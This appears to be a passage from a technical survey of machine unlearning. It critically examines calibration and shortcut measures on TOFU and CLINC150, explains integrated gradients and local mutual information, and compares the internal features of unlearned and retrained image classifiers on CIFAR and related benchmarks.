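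The results on CLINC150 were much weaker. When Wu and Lim reused the BANKING77 settings, all four methods moved Qwen3.5-0.8B further from the retrained model. After they tuned SimNPO for the new dataset, its progress in seven runs ranged from −0.24 to 0.22. Over 48 deleted intents, the average reduction in distance was 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.090. Retained accuracy held steady or improved and ECE fell in all seven runs, but a method that barely forgets can easily achieve this.

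CLINC150's intent names may be part of the difficulty, since the retrained models recognised between 51% and 78% of the deleted messages in the three groups tested with both names and codes as labels. But replacing the names with codes only changed SimNPO's progress from 0.22 to 0.28 in one group, from 0.22 to 0.13 in another and from −0.24 to 0.02 in the third.

The retrained models were fine-tuned without the deleted messages, but their pretraining data may have included BANKING77, which has been public since 2020. The experiments do not remove knowledge gained in pretraining. Only one model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has the full set of nine runs per method, and each BANKING77 group contains only four intents. Wu and Lim chose those intents from ones that the full model classified well and confidently. Deleting poorly learned intents would leave less to forget, and the side effects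 on the others could differ.

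## Multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors: calibration and shortcut words

Wu and Lim's calibration limit revealed failures that accuracy had not. However, a model can stay within such a limit and still rely on shortcuts, because expected calibration error (ECE) depends only on the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.

Bihani and Rayz call this the reliability paradox in *The Reliability Paradox*. They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text-classification tasks, then measured each model's ECE and the share of its predictions that relied on shortcuts. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, all five models had an ECE of 0.01 and shortcut shares of 92% to 97%. On a hate-speech task, the shortcut shares were similar, at 92% to 95%, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts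 mostly led to right answers on AG News but to many more wrong ones on hate speech.

They also make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support it less well. On a grammar task, BERT had the lowest ECE (0.11) and the highest shortcut share (67%). On a question-classification task, BERT again had the highest share (97%) but by far the worst ECE (0.39).

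A high share is not always a fault either. The shortcuts on AG News include "President" and "Minister", which are typical of world news, and Bihani and Rayz accept that such words can be genuine cues. Shortcuts can also mislead, as when a model classified an article about diplomacy as business because it mentioned "oil-rich Venezuela".

In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, Shukla and Modi (2026) applied the same approach to unlearning. They report that language models stay well calibrated after unlearning but rely more on shortcuts. They measure shortcuts by combining one calculation on the model with one on the dataset.

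### Integrated gradients: which words moved the answer

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a model's output among the features of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to fix a problem with ordinary gradients, which can be zero for a feature that affected the output. For example, if $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the output stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero.

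Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, to the actual input $x$. If $F$ is the model's output, feature $i$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions of all features add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

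Suppose a model's score for option A depends on three words in a question: the author's name, "parenting" and "does". Each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and the score is

$$F_A=2\,x_{\text{name}}\,x_{\text{parenting}}+0.5\,x_{\text{does}} .$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient for the name at position $\alpha$ on the line is $2\alpha$, which averages 1. The name and "parenting" therefore get 1 each and "does" gets 0.5, for a total of 2.5. We can't tell from these numbers that the name and "parenting" only count when both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network. A decision rule includes how a model combines its features, so integrated gradients can describe only part of it.

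A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector called an embedding. The software computes an attribution for each coordinate of this vector and combines them into one score per word. It approximates the integral with a sum, and Shukla and Modi use 50 steps. In the invented example, 50 steps would give 1.02, 1.02 and 0.5, a total within 2% of the exact one.

The choice of baseline matters more. Shukla and Modi describe the baseline as a random vector in one part of their paper and as all zeros in another. Suppose the baseline in the invented case is 0.5 for the name, 0.5 for "parenting" and −1 for "does". The score at this baseline is still zero and the attributions still total 2.5, but the name and "parenting" now get 0.75 each and "does" gets 1. Changing only the baseline has made the least important of the three words the most important.

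The experiment probably used zeros as the baseline, since they are described alongside the evaluation's other settings. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, though they note that an all-zero input isn't a valid text. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) found that constant, averaged or blurred baselines build in assumptions about colour or texture that make attributions biased and fragile.

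Mathematical arguments for the method don't remove this dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs apply to a class of methods chosen in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

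A word's attribution also depends on which output is being explained. Shukla and Modi explain the score of the option the model chose. Suppose option B's score in the invented case is $0.5\,x_{\text{does}}$. The word "does" then adds 0.5 to both scores and has no effect on the choice between the options, yet it gets an attribution of 0.5 for option A. Explaining the difference between the two scores would give it an attribution of zero.

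### Local mutual information: which words go with a label

Local mutual information (LMI) is a statistic of the dataset and does not involve the model. For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)} .$$

The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among texts containing the word than in the whole dataset. The factor $p(w,y)$ gives more weight to frequent words. As an example, take 1,000 film reviews, of which half are positive:

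| Word | Reviews with the word | Of these, positive | LMI with "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | 40 | 36 | 0.021 |
| the | 900 | 460 | 0.010 |
| sublime | 4 | 4 | 0.003 |

"The" scores more than three times as high as "sublime", although 460 positive reviews out of 900 is well within what chance would produce.

*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) combines the two calculations. It ranks the words for each label by LMI and treats the top 5% as likely shortcuts, because that cutoff captured most of the shortcut words in practice. Shukla and Modi use the same cutoff and call a prediction shortcut-cued if at least one of the ten words with the highest attributions is in the top 5% for the predicted label. Bihani and Rayz look only at the top three words, so the shares in the two papers are not comparable.

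The measure is based on the idea that answering a question about a fictitious author depends on names, places, dates and book titles. Each of these occurs in few questions and so should have a low LMI. A word with a high LMI is unlikely to identify the fact being asked about, so Shukla and Modi treat strong attribution to such a word as a sign that the model relied on a correlation.

### Calibration after unlearning

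Shukla and Modi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors in TOFU, the benchmark of invented biographies. They also made retrained models by fine-tuning without 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and unlearned the same data from the full model with gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference, NPO and DPO. They tested the models on a version of TOFU with four shuffled options per question, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the four option letters.

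The table shows the results on the retained authors after the 10% deletion. The Brier score is summed over all options, so a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Shortcut share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.266 | 0.516 | 1.144 | 80.0% |
| Full | 0.694 | 0.039 | 0.410 | 85.0% |
| Retrained | 0.639 | 0.038 | 0.478 | 90.0% |
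| GA | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.841 | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0.476 | 0.133 | 0.689 | 92.5% |
| NPO | 0.527 | 0.101 | 0.601 | 92.5% |
| DPO | 0.483 | 0.052 | 0.648 | 92.5% |

Only DPO kept ECE close to the full model's. The other three methods raised it to between 2.6 and 5.4 times the full model's value, so the claim that unlearned models stay well calibrated holds for one of the four methods here.

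DPO's ECE stayed low because the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, not because it kept what the full model knew. Accuracy on the retained authors fell by 21 points, and the Brier score rose more than two thirds of the way to that of a uniform guess. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE, so the DPO model's average confidence was between 0.43 and 0.54, compared with at least 0.65 for the full model.

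The same pattern appeared after the 1% deletion for all four methods. Their ECE on the retained authors was between 0.026 and 0.033, lower than the full model's 0.040 and the retrained model's 0.047, but accuracy dropped from 68.3% to between 56.9% and 59.1%. A developer who checked only ECE would have concluded that unlearning had slightly improved the model.

Part of this loss may come from compressing the model rather than from unlearning. To save computation, Shukla and Modi ran the unlearning with small matrices added to a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The four methods use different loss functions and were applied to only 40 questions, yet their scores ended within about two points of each other, which could be because they share the compressed model. Testing a compressed copy of the full model without any unlearning would show how much compression contributes.

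### How the number of bins affects ECE

Shukla and Modi calculated ECE with ten bins of equal width and repeated the calculation with 20, 33 and 100. The number of bins made little difference on the retained authors. After the 10% deletion, the full model's ECE was 0.039, 0.040, 0.041 and 0.051 as the number of bins increased, and the DPO model's was 0.052, 0.052, 0.054 and 0.062.

On the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, the full model's ECE rose from 0.174 with ten bins to 0.298 with 100, and the DPO model's rose from 0.212 to 0.412. With 100 bins, many of these questions are alone in their bin, which can raise ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model gives its answers confidences close to 0.7, each in a separate bin. A right answer produces a gap of 0.3 and a wrong one a gap of 0.7. Since 70% of the answers are right, the expected ECE is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$.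 ECE values for a small forget set are therefore not comparable with those for a retain set of several thousand questions, even if the bins are the same.

The maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, is even less stable. For the model retrained after the 5% deletion, it was 0.140 on retained authors with 10 bins, 0.729 with 33 and 0.464 with 100. Shukla and Modi conclude that their findings on retained authors do not depend on the choice of bins. That is convincing for ECE, but it is not evidence about the shortcut share.

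### Does unlearning raise the shortcut share?

All four unlearned models in the table have a higher shortcut share than the full model, but so does the retrained model, which is the reference for successful unlearning. A rise that also occurs after retraining is not a side effect of the unlearning method. The next table gives the shares on retained authors for all three deletions.

| Model | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
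|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Retrained | 87.5% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| GA | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| NPO | 85.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| DPO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

After the 5% deletion, the retrained model has a higher share than any unlearned model. Over the three deletions, the retrained models average 90% and the unlearned models 89%. Shukla and Modi note that, apart from DPO, the methods often relied on fewer shortcuts, especially after the 1% deletion. The unlearned models' shares rise steadily with the amount deleted, unlike the retrained models' shares, and this is the pattern most favourable to their claim.

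All 42 shares in the paper, including those for the forget sets, are multiples of 2.5%. A sample of 40 predictions would produce this pattern, since each prediction would count for 2.5 percentage points. Shares based on thousands of questions would almost never do so. Shukla and Modi do not state a sample size, but if it was 40, the difference between the full model and the four unlearned ones after the 10% deletion is three predictions, 34 against 37. The 95% intervals are roughly 71% to 93% and 80% to 97%. Even if both models answered the same 40 questions and all three changes went in the same direction, the $p$-value would be 0.25.

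On retained authors, the difference from the retrained model is a single prediction. The gap is larger on the forgotten authors after the 10% deletion, where the retrained model's share was 82.5% and the unlearned models' shares were between 90% and 95%, a difference of three to five predictions. For the largest difference, the $p$-value would be about 0.06 under the same favourable assumption. But after the 5% deletion, the order was reversed on the forgotten authors too, with 97.5% for retraining and DPO and 92.5% to 95% for the rest.

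Before fine-tuning, the model already has a share of 80% on retained authors and 85% on forgotten ones. It had never seen TOFU and answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, so it can hardly have learned shortcuts from the dataset. More likely, the shares are high because the rule is easy to satisfy. If one in six words in a typical question and its options is on the LMI list, ten words picked at random will include at least one listed word with probability $1-(5/6)^{10}$, or 84%. Computing the share for randomly chosen words would show how far the real shares exceed chance.

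Shukla and Modi reply to this kind of objection that the share is a comparative measure. They treat an overlap as partial evidence of reliance on correlations, and base their conclusion on how the share changes between models. They also say that changing the LMI cutoff or the number of top words moves all models' shares in the same direction and preserves their order, but they do not publish the figures. The relevant comparison is with the retrained model, whose share rises about as much as the unlearned models' shares. The preserved order is also weak evidence, because four models are tied and the retrained model differs from them by a single prediction.

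They also divide each model's F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, by its shortcut share to get a trade-off score. This score falls after unlearning, but they draw no conclusion from it because F1 falls too. The published trade-off scores for the 10% deletion do not match the formula. The full model's score should be $0.699/0.85=0.82$, but the paper gives 0.431.

### What the flagged words can do

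The four published examples come from the DPO model, which answered all four questions correctly. The flagged words are "been", "does", "about", "in" and "for". One question asks how an author's family background influences his writing about parenting. The model chose option A, about ideas of "nurturing and caring", and the measure flagged "does" and "about". But "does" occurs only in the question, and "about" occurs in the question and in all four options, so neither word can favour one option over another. The same is true of the flagged words in two of the other three examples. The exception is "for", in a question about why an author is known for his humorous writing. It occurs in all three false options but not in the true one, so it could have helped the model rule them out.

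A model that had learned only to answer A whenever a question contains "does" would be right about a quarter of the time with shuffled options. The DPO model was right 48% of the time, so it must have used something else as well.

Shuffling also makes LMI hard to interpret. If the label is the letter of the correct option and the order is random, any association between a word in the question and a letter is due to chance. Frequent words then get the highest scores, so the top 5% of words with no real association would be mainly common ones. Suppose 900 of 3,600 questions contain "does". On average, A is the correct answer to 225 of them, and an ordinary random excess of 13 gives "does" an LMI of 0.0037. For an author's name that occurs in 20 questions, A would be the correct answer to five on average, and a random excess of two gives the name an LMI of 0.0007.

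The scores in the paper are too large for this explanation alone. The LMI of "does" is 0.058 with answer A and 0.042 with answer D. If a quarter of the questions contain "does", the correct answer would need to be A in about 43% of those questions and D in 38%. Random shuffling wouldn't produce that, so either the order of the answers was not random or the LMI was calculated differently.

The formula in *The Reliability Paradox* divides each label's count by the vocabulary size instead of the number of texts, which suggests one possible difference. With 900 questions per letter and a vocabulary of 9,000 words, $p(\text{A})$ would be 0.10 instead of 0.25. Any word unrelated to the letter would then have a log ratio of $\log(0.25/0.10)=0.92$ instead of zero, and its score would be proportional to its frequency.

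It is unclear whether Shukla and Modi counted this way. Frequency cannot be the only factor, since "for" is more common in English than "been" but scores lower for the same letter (0.0025 against 0.0108). Still, all five flagged words are common function words, and LMI gives such words higher scores under either calculation.

### A shortcut that the measure can miss

The accuracy figures are better evidence of shortcuts. From the smallest deletion to the largest, the retrained models correctly answered 55.0%, 64.0% and 58.6% of the questions about authors removed from their training data, although guessing would give only about 25%. The full model, which had trained on those authors, scored between 67.2% and 70.5%. Training on an author therefore added only 6.5 to 12.5 points, so most of the full model's advantage over guessing came from something other than training on those authors.

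The published examples suggest that some answers can be guessed from the question, as when an author who writes about parenting has parents whose jobs involve caring for animals and nature, and others from the wording of the options. In two of the four examples, the three false options follow one template, and the true one is longer and worded differently. A list of high-LMI words may include part of the template, such as "for", but a model can also use this cue by comparing the options, without relying on any one word. Testing a model on the options without the question would show how much this cue raises accuracy.

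Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 26% and apparently could not use either source. Its F1 score on retained authors was 0.146. If F1 is averaged over the four letters, a model that always chose the same letter would score about 0.10, so this model probably chose one letter most of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors may have taught it to compare the options.

After the 10% deletion, the NPO model scored 53.4% on the forgotten authors and 52.7% on the retained ones, and the gradient-difference model scored 47.4% and 47.6%. Both scored lower on the forgotten authors than the retrained model, which had never seen them, so unlearning removed more than the facts about those authors. It probably also weakened the models' ability to pick out a plausible option. If so, they would rely less on this shortcut than before, even though their measured shortcut share went up.

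Testing whether a model depends on a word requires changing the word. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that altering an input can lower a model's score just because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, but rewording avoids most of this problem. For example, "How does his background influence his writing?" can become "In what way did his background influence his writing?" If the unlearned model changed its answer more often than the retrained one, that would be evidence that unlearning had made its decision rule worse. Shukla and Modi acknowledge as limitations that they did not test robustness and used only one model and one benchmark.

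Without such a test, there is only weak evidence that unlearning itself pushes models towards shortcuts. The claim that good calibration doesn't guarantee a sound decision rule is much better supported, because it follows from the definition of ECE rather than from 40 predictions.

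## Deleting one image class in every group: similar outputs from different internal features

Shukla and Modi looked for changed decision rules in the words of a question. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, instead compared the internal features of unlearned and retrained image classifiers on the same inputs. They deleted one class from each of the 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100, for example one of the five kinds of fish. The features often differed even when forget accuracy was close to the target, and the differences affected what happened when training continued.

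### What counts as a feature

The last layer of a classifier turns a vector $\phi(x)$, the model's representation of image $x$, into one score per class. The individual numbers in this vector have no fixed meaning, so the fifth number may respond to something different in a copy of the network trained with another random seed. Researchers can still compare which images get high or low values.

Principal component analysis finds the strongest patterns. Dolgova and colleagues pass $N$ images through a model, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and subtract each column's average to get $\tilde\Phi$. Then

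$$\tilde\Phi\tilde\Phi^\top=\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top ,$$

where $u_i$ is a pattern with one number per image and $\lambda_i$ is its strength. One pattern might be high for photographs with a blue background and low for the rest, though nothing guarantees that a pattern has such a simple description.

They train 20 models with different seeds, take the 75 strongest patterns from each, and group the patterns whose correlation is above a threshold. Each group counts as one feature $t$, with an average pattern $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$.

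### Identical outputs that separate after one step

Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give identical outputs on all $N$ images. A developer then takes one gradient step on image $x_i$, changing only the last layer. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, the output for image $x_j$ changes by

$$-\eta\,\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle\,g_i .$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the same for both models because their outputs were identical. Any new disagreement must therefore come from the overlap $\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle$, which also governed the local damage in linear regression. Adding up over all $N$ possible steps gives

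$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F^{+}_{\text{retrain},i}-F^{+}_{U,i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\bigl\lVert\Phi_{\text{retrain}}\Phi_{\text{retrain}}^\top-\Phi_U\Phi_U^\top\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $F^{+}_{M,i}$ contains model $M$'s outputs on all the images after the step on $x_i$.

An example with two images and a single output shows the effect. The retrained model represents the images as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and has last-layer weights $(2,1)$. The unlearned model represents them as $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ and has weights $(2,-1)$. Both models output 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. A gradient step on the first image with $\eta g=1$ lowers the first weight by 1 in both models, so both now output 1 for that image. The retrained model still outputs 1 for the second image, but the unlearned model's output falls to 0.2.

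Two retrained models with different seeds would also separate in this way, so a disagreement after one step counts against the unlearning method only if it is larger than the usual disagreement between retrained models. The formula also divides by the size of the gradient. When both models classify a retained image correctly and confidently, the gradient is close to zero and a step changes little. Training again on deleted images that both models get wrong is more likely to expose a difference, because the gradient is large.

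### When retraining needs a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues construct an example in which unlearning cannot match retraining just by weakening features that the full model already has. Each input has a shortcut $s$ and a pair of numbers $(z_1,z_2)$, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The product of the two numbers can predict the label, though neither number does by itself. The deleted share of the data is $\varepsilon$, and $c$ sets the size of the shortcut.

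| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut $s$ | Product $z_1z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | $1-\varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $\varepsilon y$ |
| Deleted | $\varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $-(1-\varepsilon)y$ |

With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the product agrees weakly with the label in 95% of the data and disagrees strongly in the other 5%. The two effects cancel exactly, since $0.95\times0.05=0.05\times0.95$, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. After the deletion, the product always has the same sign as the label.

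The network's output is effectively $f=as+b\,z_1z_2$, with $b=0$ in the full model. During retraining, $a$ and $b$ both grow, but $b$ eventually grows exponentially faster because it is a product of two weights that reinforce each other. The share of the total feature strength that comes from the shortcut $s$ therefore goes to zero, even though $a$ never stops growing.

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, which a real training run may not come close to. With $c=1$, initial weights of size 1 and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the equations imply that the product overtakes the shortcut after about $10^{30}$ units of training time, when the loss is around $10^{-30}$. With $c=0.1$, the product is stronger from the start. A real training run would therefore switch from the shortcut to the product only if the shortcut were weak enough. The claim that retraining learns something new doesn't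 depend on this switch, because $b$ starts to grow as soon as retraining begins.

Random-label unlearning settles on a different balance. As in logistic regression, it pushes the output on the deleted inputs to zero. On those inputs $f=y\,(ac-(1-\varepsilon)b)$, which is zero when $ac=(1-\varepsilon)b$. The shortcut's strength is $(ac)^2$ and the product's strength works out as $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)b^2$, so their ratio is

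$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2b^2}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)b^2}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The ratio is 9.5 for a 5% deletion and 49.5 for a 1% deletion, whereas under retraining it goes to zero. Adding training on the retain set leads to the same limit. The problem is again the target for the deleted data. The product is reversed on the deleted inputs, so a retrained model eventually gives them the wrong label with high confidence, while training on random labels pushes the model toward 50% confidence.

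Gradient ascent (GA) shifts the balance towards the product and eventually matches the retrained model's ratio. Dolgova and colleagues prove that, for long training runs, this takes a fixed fraction of the retraining time, which approaches 1 if the shortcut is strong or the initial weights are small. For $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, their formula gives a fraction of about 0.3 with initial weights of size 1 and about 0.9 with size 0.1.

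These fractions measure training time, not computation. If every step uses a whole dataset, a GA step processes the deleted 5% of the data and a retraining step processes the other 95%, so GA would need only about a nineteenth of the computation for the same training time. Someone would still have to stop GA at the right moment, and identifying that moment requires a retrained model.

### A measure of missing features

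For real networks, Dolgova and colleagues measure how much of a reference group's features another group lacks. Let $\mathcal R$ be the reference group of models and $\mathcal M$ the group under test. For each feature in $\mathcal R$, they find the most similar pattern in any model in $\mathcal M$, call its absolute correlation $\rho_t$, and turn this into a penalty:

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\{1,\rho_t/\gamma\}^2},\qquad D(\mathcal R,\mathcal M)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}} .$$

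The threshold $\gamma$ sets how close a match must be to avoid any penalty. Suppose $\gamma=0.6$ and the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 1. If their best matches have correlations of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalties are 0 and 0.87 and the discrepancy is 0.21. If the stronger feature has the 0.3 correlation instead, the discrepancy rises to 0.84.

The result depends on which models serve as the reference. The measure captures features that unlearning failed to keep or learn when the reference is the retrained models, and features that the unlearned models have but the retrained models lack when the reference is the unlearned models. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the discrepancies between the full and retrained models were similar in size in both directions, so retraining added features as well as removing them.

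The measure is also lenient. One good match among the 1,500 patterns from 20 models is enough, even if the other 19 models lack the feature. The measure also does not penalize a matched feature for having the wrong strength, and Dolgova and colleagues found large differences in strength for several methods.

### Eight methods and a flower test

For the main test, Dolgova and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to fine-tune ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer already trained on a large image collection. Deleting the 20 classes removed 20% of the training data. After unlearning, they froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to classify photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

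In the table, "missing features" is the discrepancy measured on the flower photographs, with the retrained models as the reference. Accuracies are percentages. Representation Unlearning edits the features directly. The retrained model's test accuracy is only 70.8% because the CIFAR-100 test set still contains the deleted classes.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Missing features | Flower accuracy |
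|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0 | 90.29 |
| Full | – | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation Unlearning | 100.0 | 2.8 | 70.6 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 94.9 | 0.9 | 66.3 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 0.3 | 65.0 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
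| NegGrad+ | 97.2 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 93.7 | 2.1 | 65.4 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 93.3 | 0.4 | 65.1 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

On flowers, the model retrained without the deleted data was slightly more accurate than the full model, while approximate unlearning lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. Accuracy mostly fell as more features went missing, except with NegGrad+.

However, retain accuracy, a standard metric, predicts the loss at least as well as missing features do. It ranks the eight methods in the same order as flower accuracy, apart from a tie at 100%. Its correlation with flower accuracy is 0.95, compared with −0.89 for missing features. With only eight methods, the difference between these correlations means little. But retain accuracy's strong correlation weakens the claim that standard scores hid the damage, since a fall from 100% to 93.3% would already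 have warned a developer.

Forgetting may not be the main cause of the loss either. Plain fine-tuning has no forgetting term, yet it lowered flower accuracy by 10.7 points. The extra training may have overwritten useful features the model learned before CIFAR-100. Continuing to fine-tune the full model on all the data with the same settings would show how much of the loss comes from further training alone.

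The flower test alone is not enough to judge an unlearning method. Influence unlearning preserved nearly all of the model's flower accuracy because it barely changed the model, which still classified every deleted image correctly.

### Staying put and going astray

An unlearned model can fail to match the retrained model's features by staying close to the full model, or by moving away from it without getting closer to the retrained one. Influence unlearning left the model nearly unchanged. Representation Unlearning moved away, but on the deleted images its features differed more from the retrained model's than those of any of the other seven methods, including influence unlearning. It also came closest to the retrained model, on average, on retain, forget and test accuracy, so those three scores did not reflect the mismatch in features.

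Dolgova and colleagues found a similar spread across methods with a ResNet-56. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, most methods stayed close to the full model. Another test involved a plausible shortcut. Its forget set, 4.64% of the training images, contained sea animals with blue borders and plants with green ones. The methods again differed from one another.

To test whether the mismatch affects relearning, they trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the deleted images, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Models whose features were further from the retrained model's generally also differed more from it in relearned accuracy, some scoring higher and others lower. The full model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster.

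### Restoring the missing features

A correlation across eight methods could have other causes, so Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They removed patterns that only the unlearned model had and added the retrained model's responses for patterns it lacked. They worked in four stages, each covering more of the discrepancy, and trained a new last layer after each one.

For SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on images of flowers and pets, while adding random features did not. Replacing unwanted features with missing ones also brought relearning closer to that of the retrained model. A control that removed the same features but added random ones helped less, so part of the benefit came from the removals. For AMUN, the targeted replacement improved relearning, but the random control made it worse.

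The random control for the flower test is weak. It adds projections of the unlearned model's own activations, which a linear last layer could already compute, so it provides no new information. The targeted version instead adds the output of another, better network. A stricter control would add retrained features that the unlearned model already matches, or features from the full model. If those helped just as much, the gain would come from adding any good features, whether or not they were the missing ones. The experiments still show that the features SalUn lost were useful for recognising flowers.

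### Independent comparisons

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, address the objection that retrained models also differ from each other. They deleted one class from CIFAR-10, trained ten ResNet-18 models without it, and measured the similarity of representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA). In the notation used above, with $A$ and $B$ as the two models,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^A_i\lambda^B_j\,\langle u^A_i,u^B_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^A_i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^B_j)^2}} .$$

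A score of 1 means that the patterns and their proportions are the same. Yong and colleagues also trained the models on five deleted images and counted the epochs each model needed to recognise 90% of new images of the deleted class. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and SCRUB trains the model to diverge from the original on the forget set. POUR-D is a version of the projection method POUR.

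| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained models, deleted class | Epochs to relearn (successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.65 | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10) |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 | never (0 of 3) |

Similarity between retrained models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836, and all four unlearned models fall well outside that range. SSD and POUR-D are barely more similar to the retrained models than the full model is, and they relearned the class sooner than the retrained models did. Amnesiac's features changed, but not toward those of the retrained models, and it never relearned the class. SCRUB relearned the class quickly, but this means little because its accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to zero by then.

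CKA gives one score for both directions of comparison, so it cannot distinguish missing features from unwanted ones. It can also mislead when retrained models vary a lot. In Dolgova and colleagues' ResNet-56 experiment, the model unlearned with AMUN was about as similar to one retrained model as a second retrained model was.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* tests a model's internal features with a linear probe, a new last layer trained on the frozen features using all the data, including the deleted class. After random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class, forget accuracy was 0%, but the probe correctly classified 92.5% of the class, close to the 94.0% for the original model. With features from a model retrained without the class, the probe still reached 77.4%, so only the difference of about 15 points can count as a trace of the deleted data. On CIFAR-100, the random-label features scored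 lower than the retrained ones (79.0% against 85.2%), so by this standard they showed no trace of the deleted class.

The same paper includes a simpler and more convincing experiment. Applying random-label unlearning to the last layer alone still reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and retain accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than after updating the whole network. The features were identical to the full model's because the earlier layers were not updated. Forget and retain accuracy can therefore look excellent even when unlearning has left every internal feature in place.

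### Should unlearning control outputs or internals?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that resemblance to a retrained model is the wrong goal. People who ask for unlearning want a model to stop producing certain outputs, so a developer should guarantee that directly. For a test $a$ that is 1 if an output is acceptable as an answer and 0 if it is not, they require

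$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}[a=1]\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{\text{forget}}[a=0]\ge\beta .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.9$, the model must answer acceptably on at least 95% of retained inputs and fail on at least 90% of the inputs it should forget. The developer can choose a test for accuracy, leaked personal details or copied text, and check both conditions on a sample.

Their best argument is that a retrained model may not meet the requester's needs. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures still drew SpongeBob when prompted. On ImageNet, retraining lowered accuracy on the deleted images from 84% to 33%, but the share whose true label fell outside the 95% prediction set rose only from 6% to 8%. Retraining may be enough for someone who only withdraws her own photographs, but someone who wants the character or the category gone needs more.

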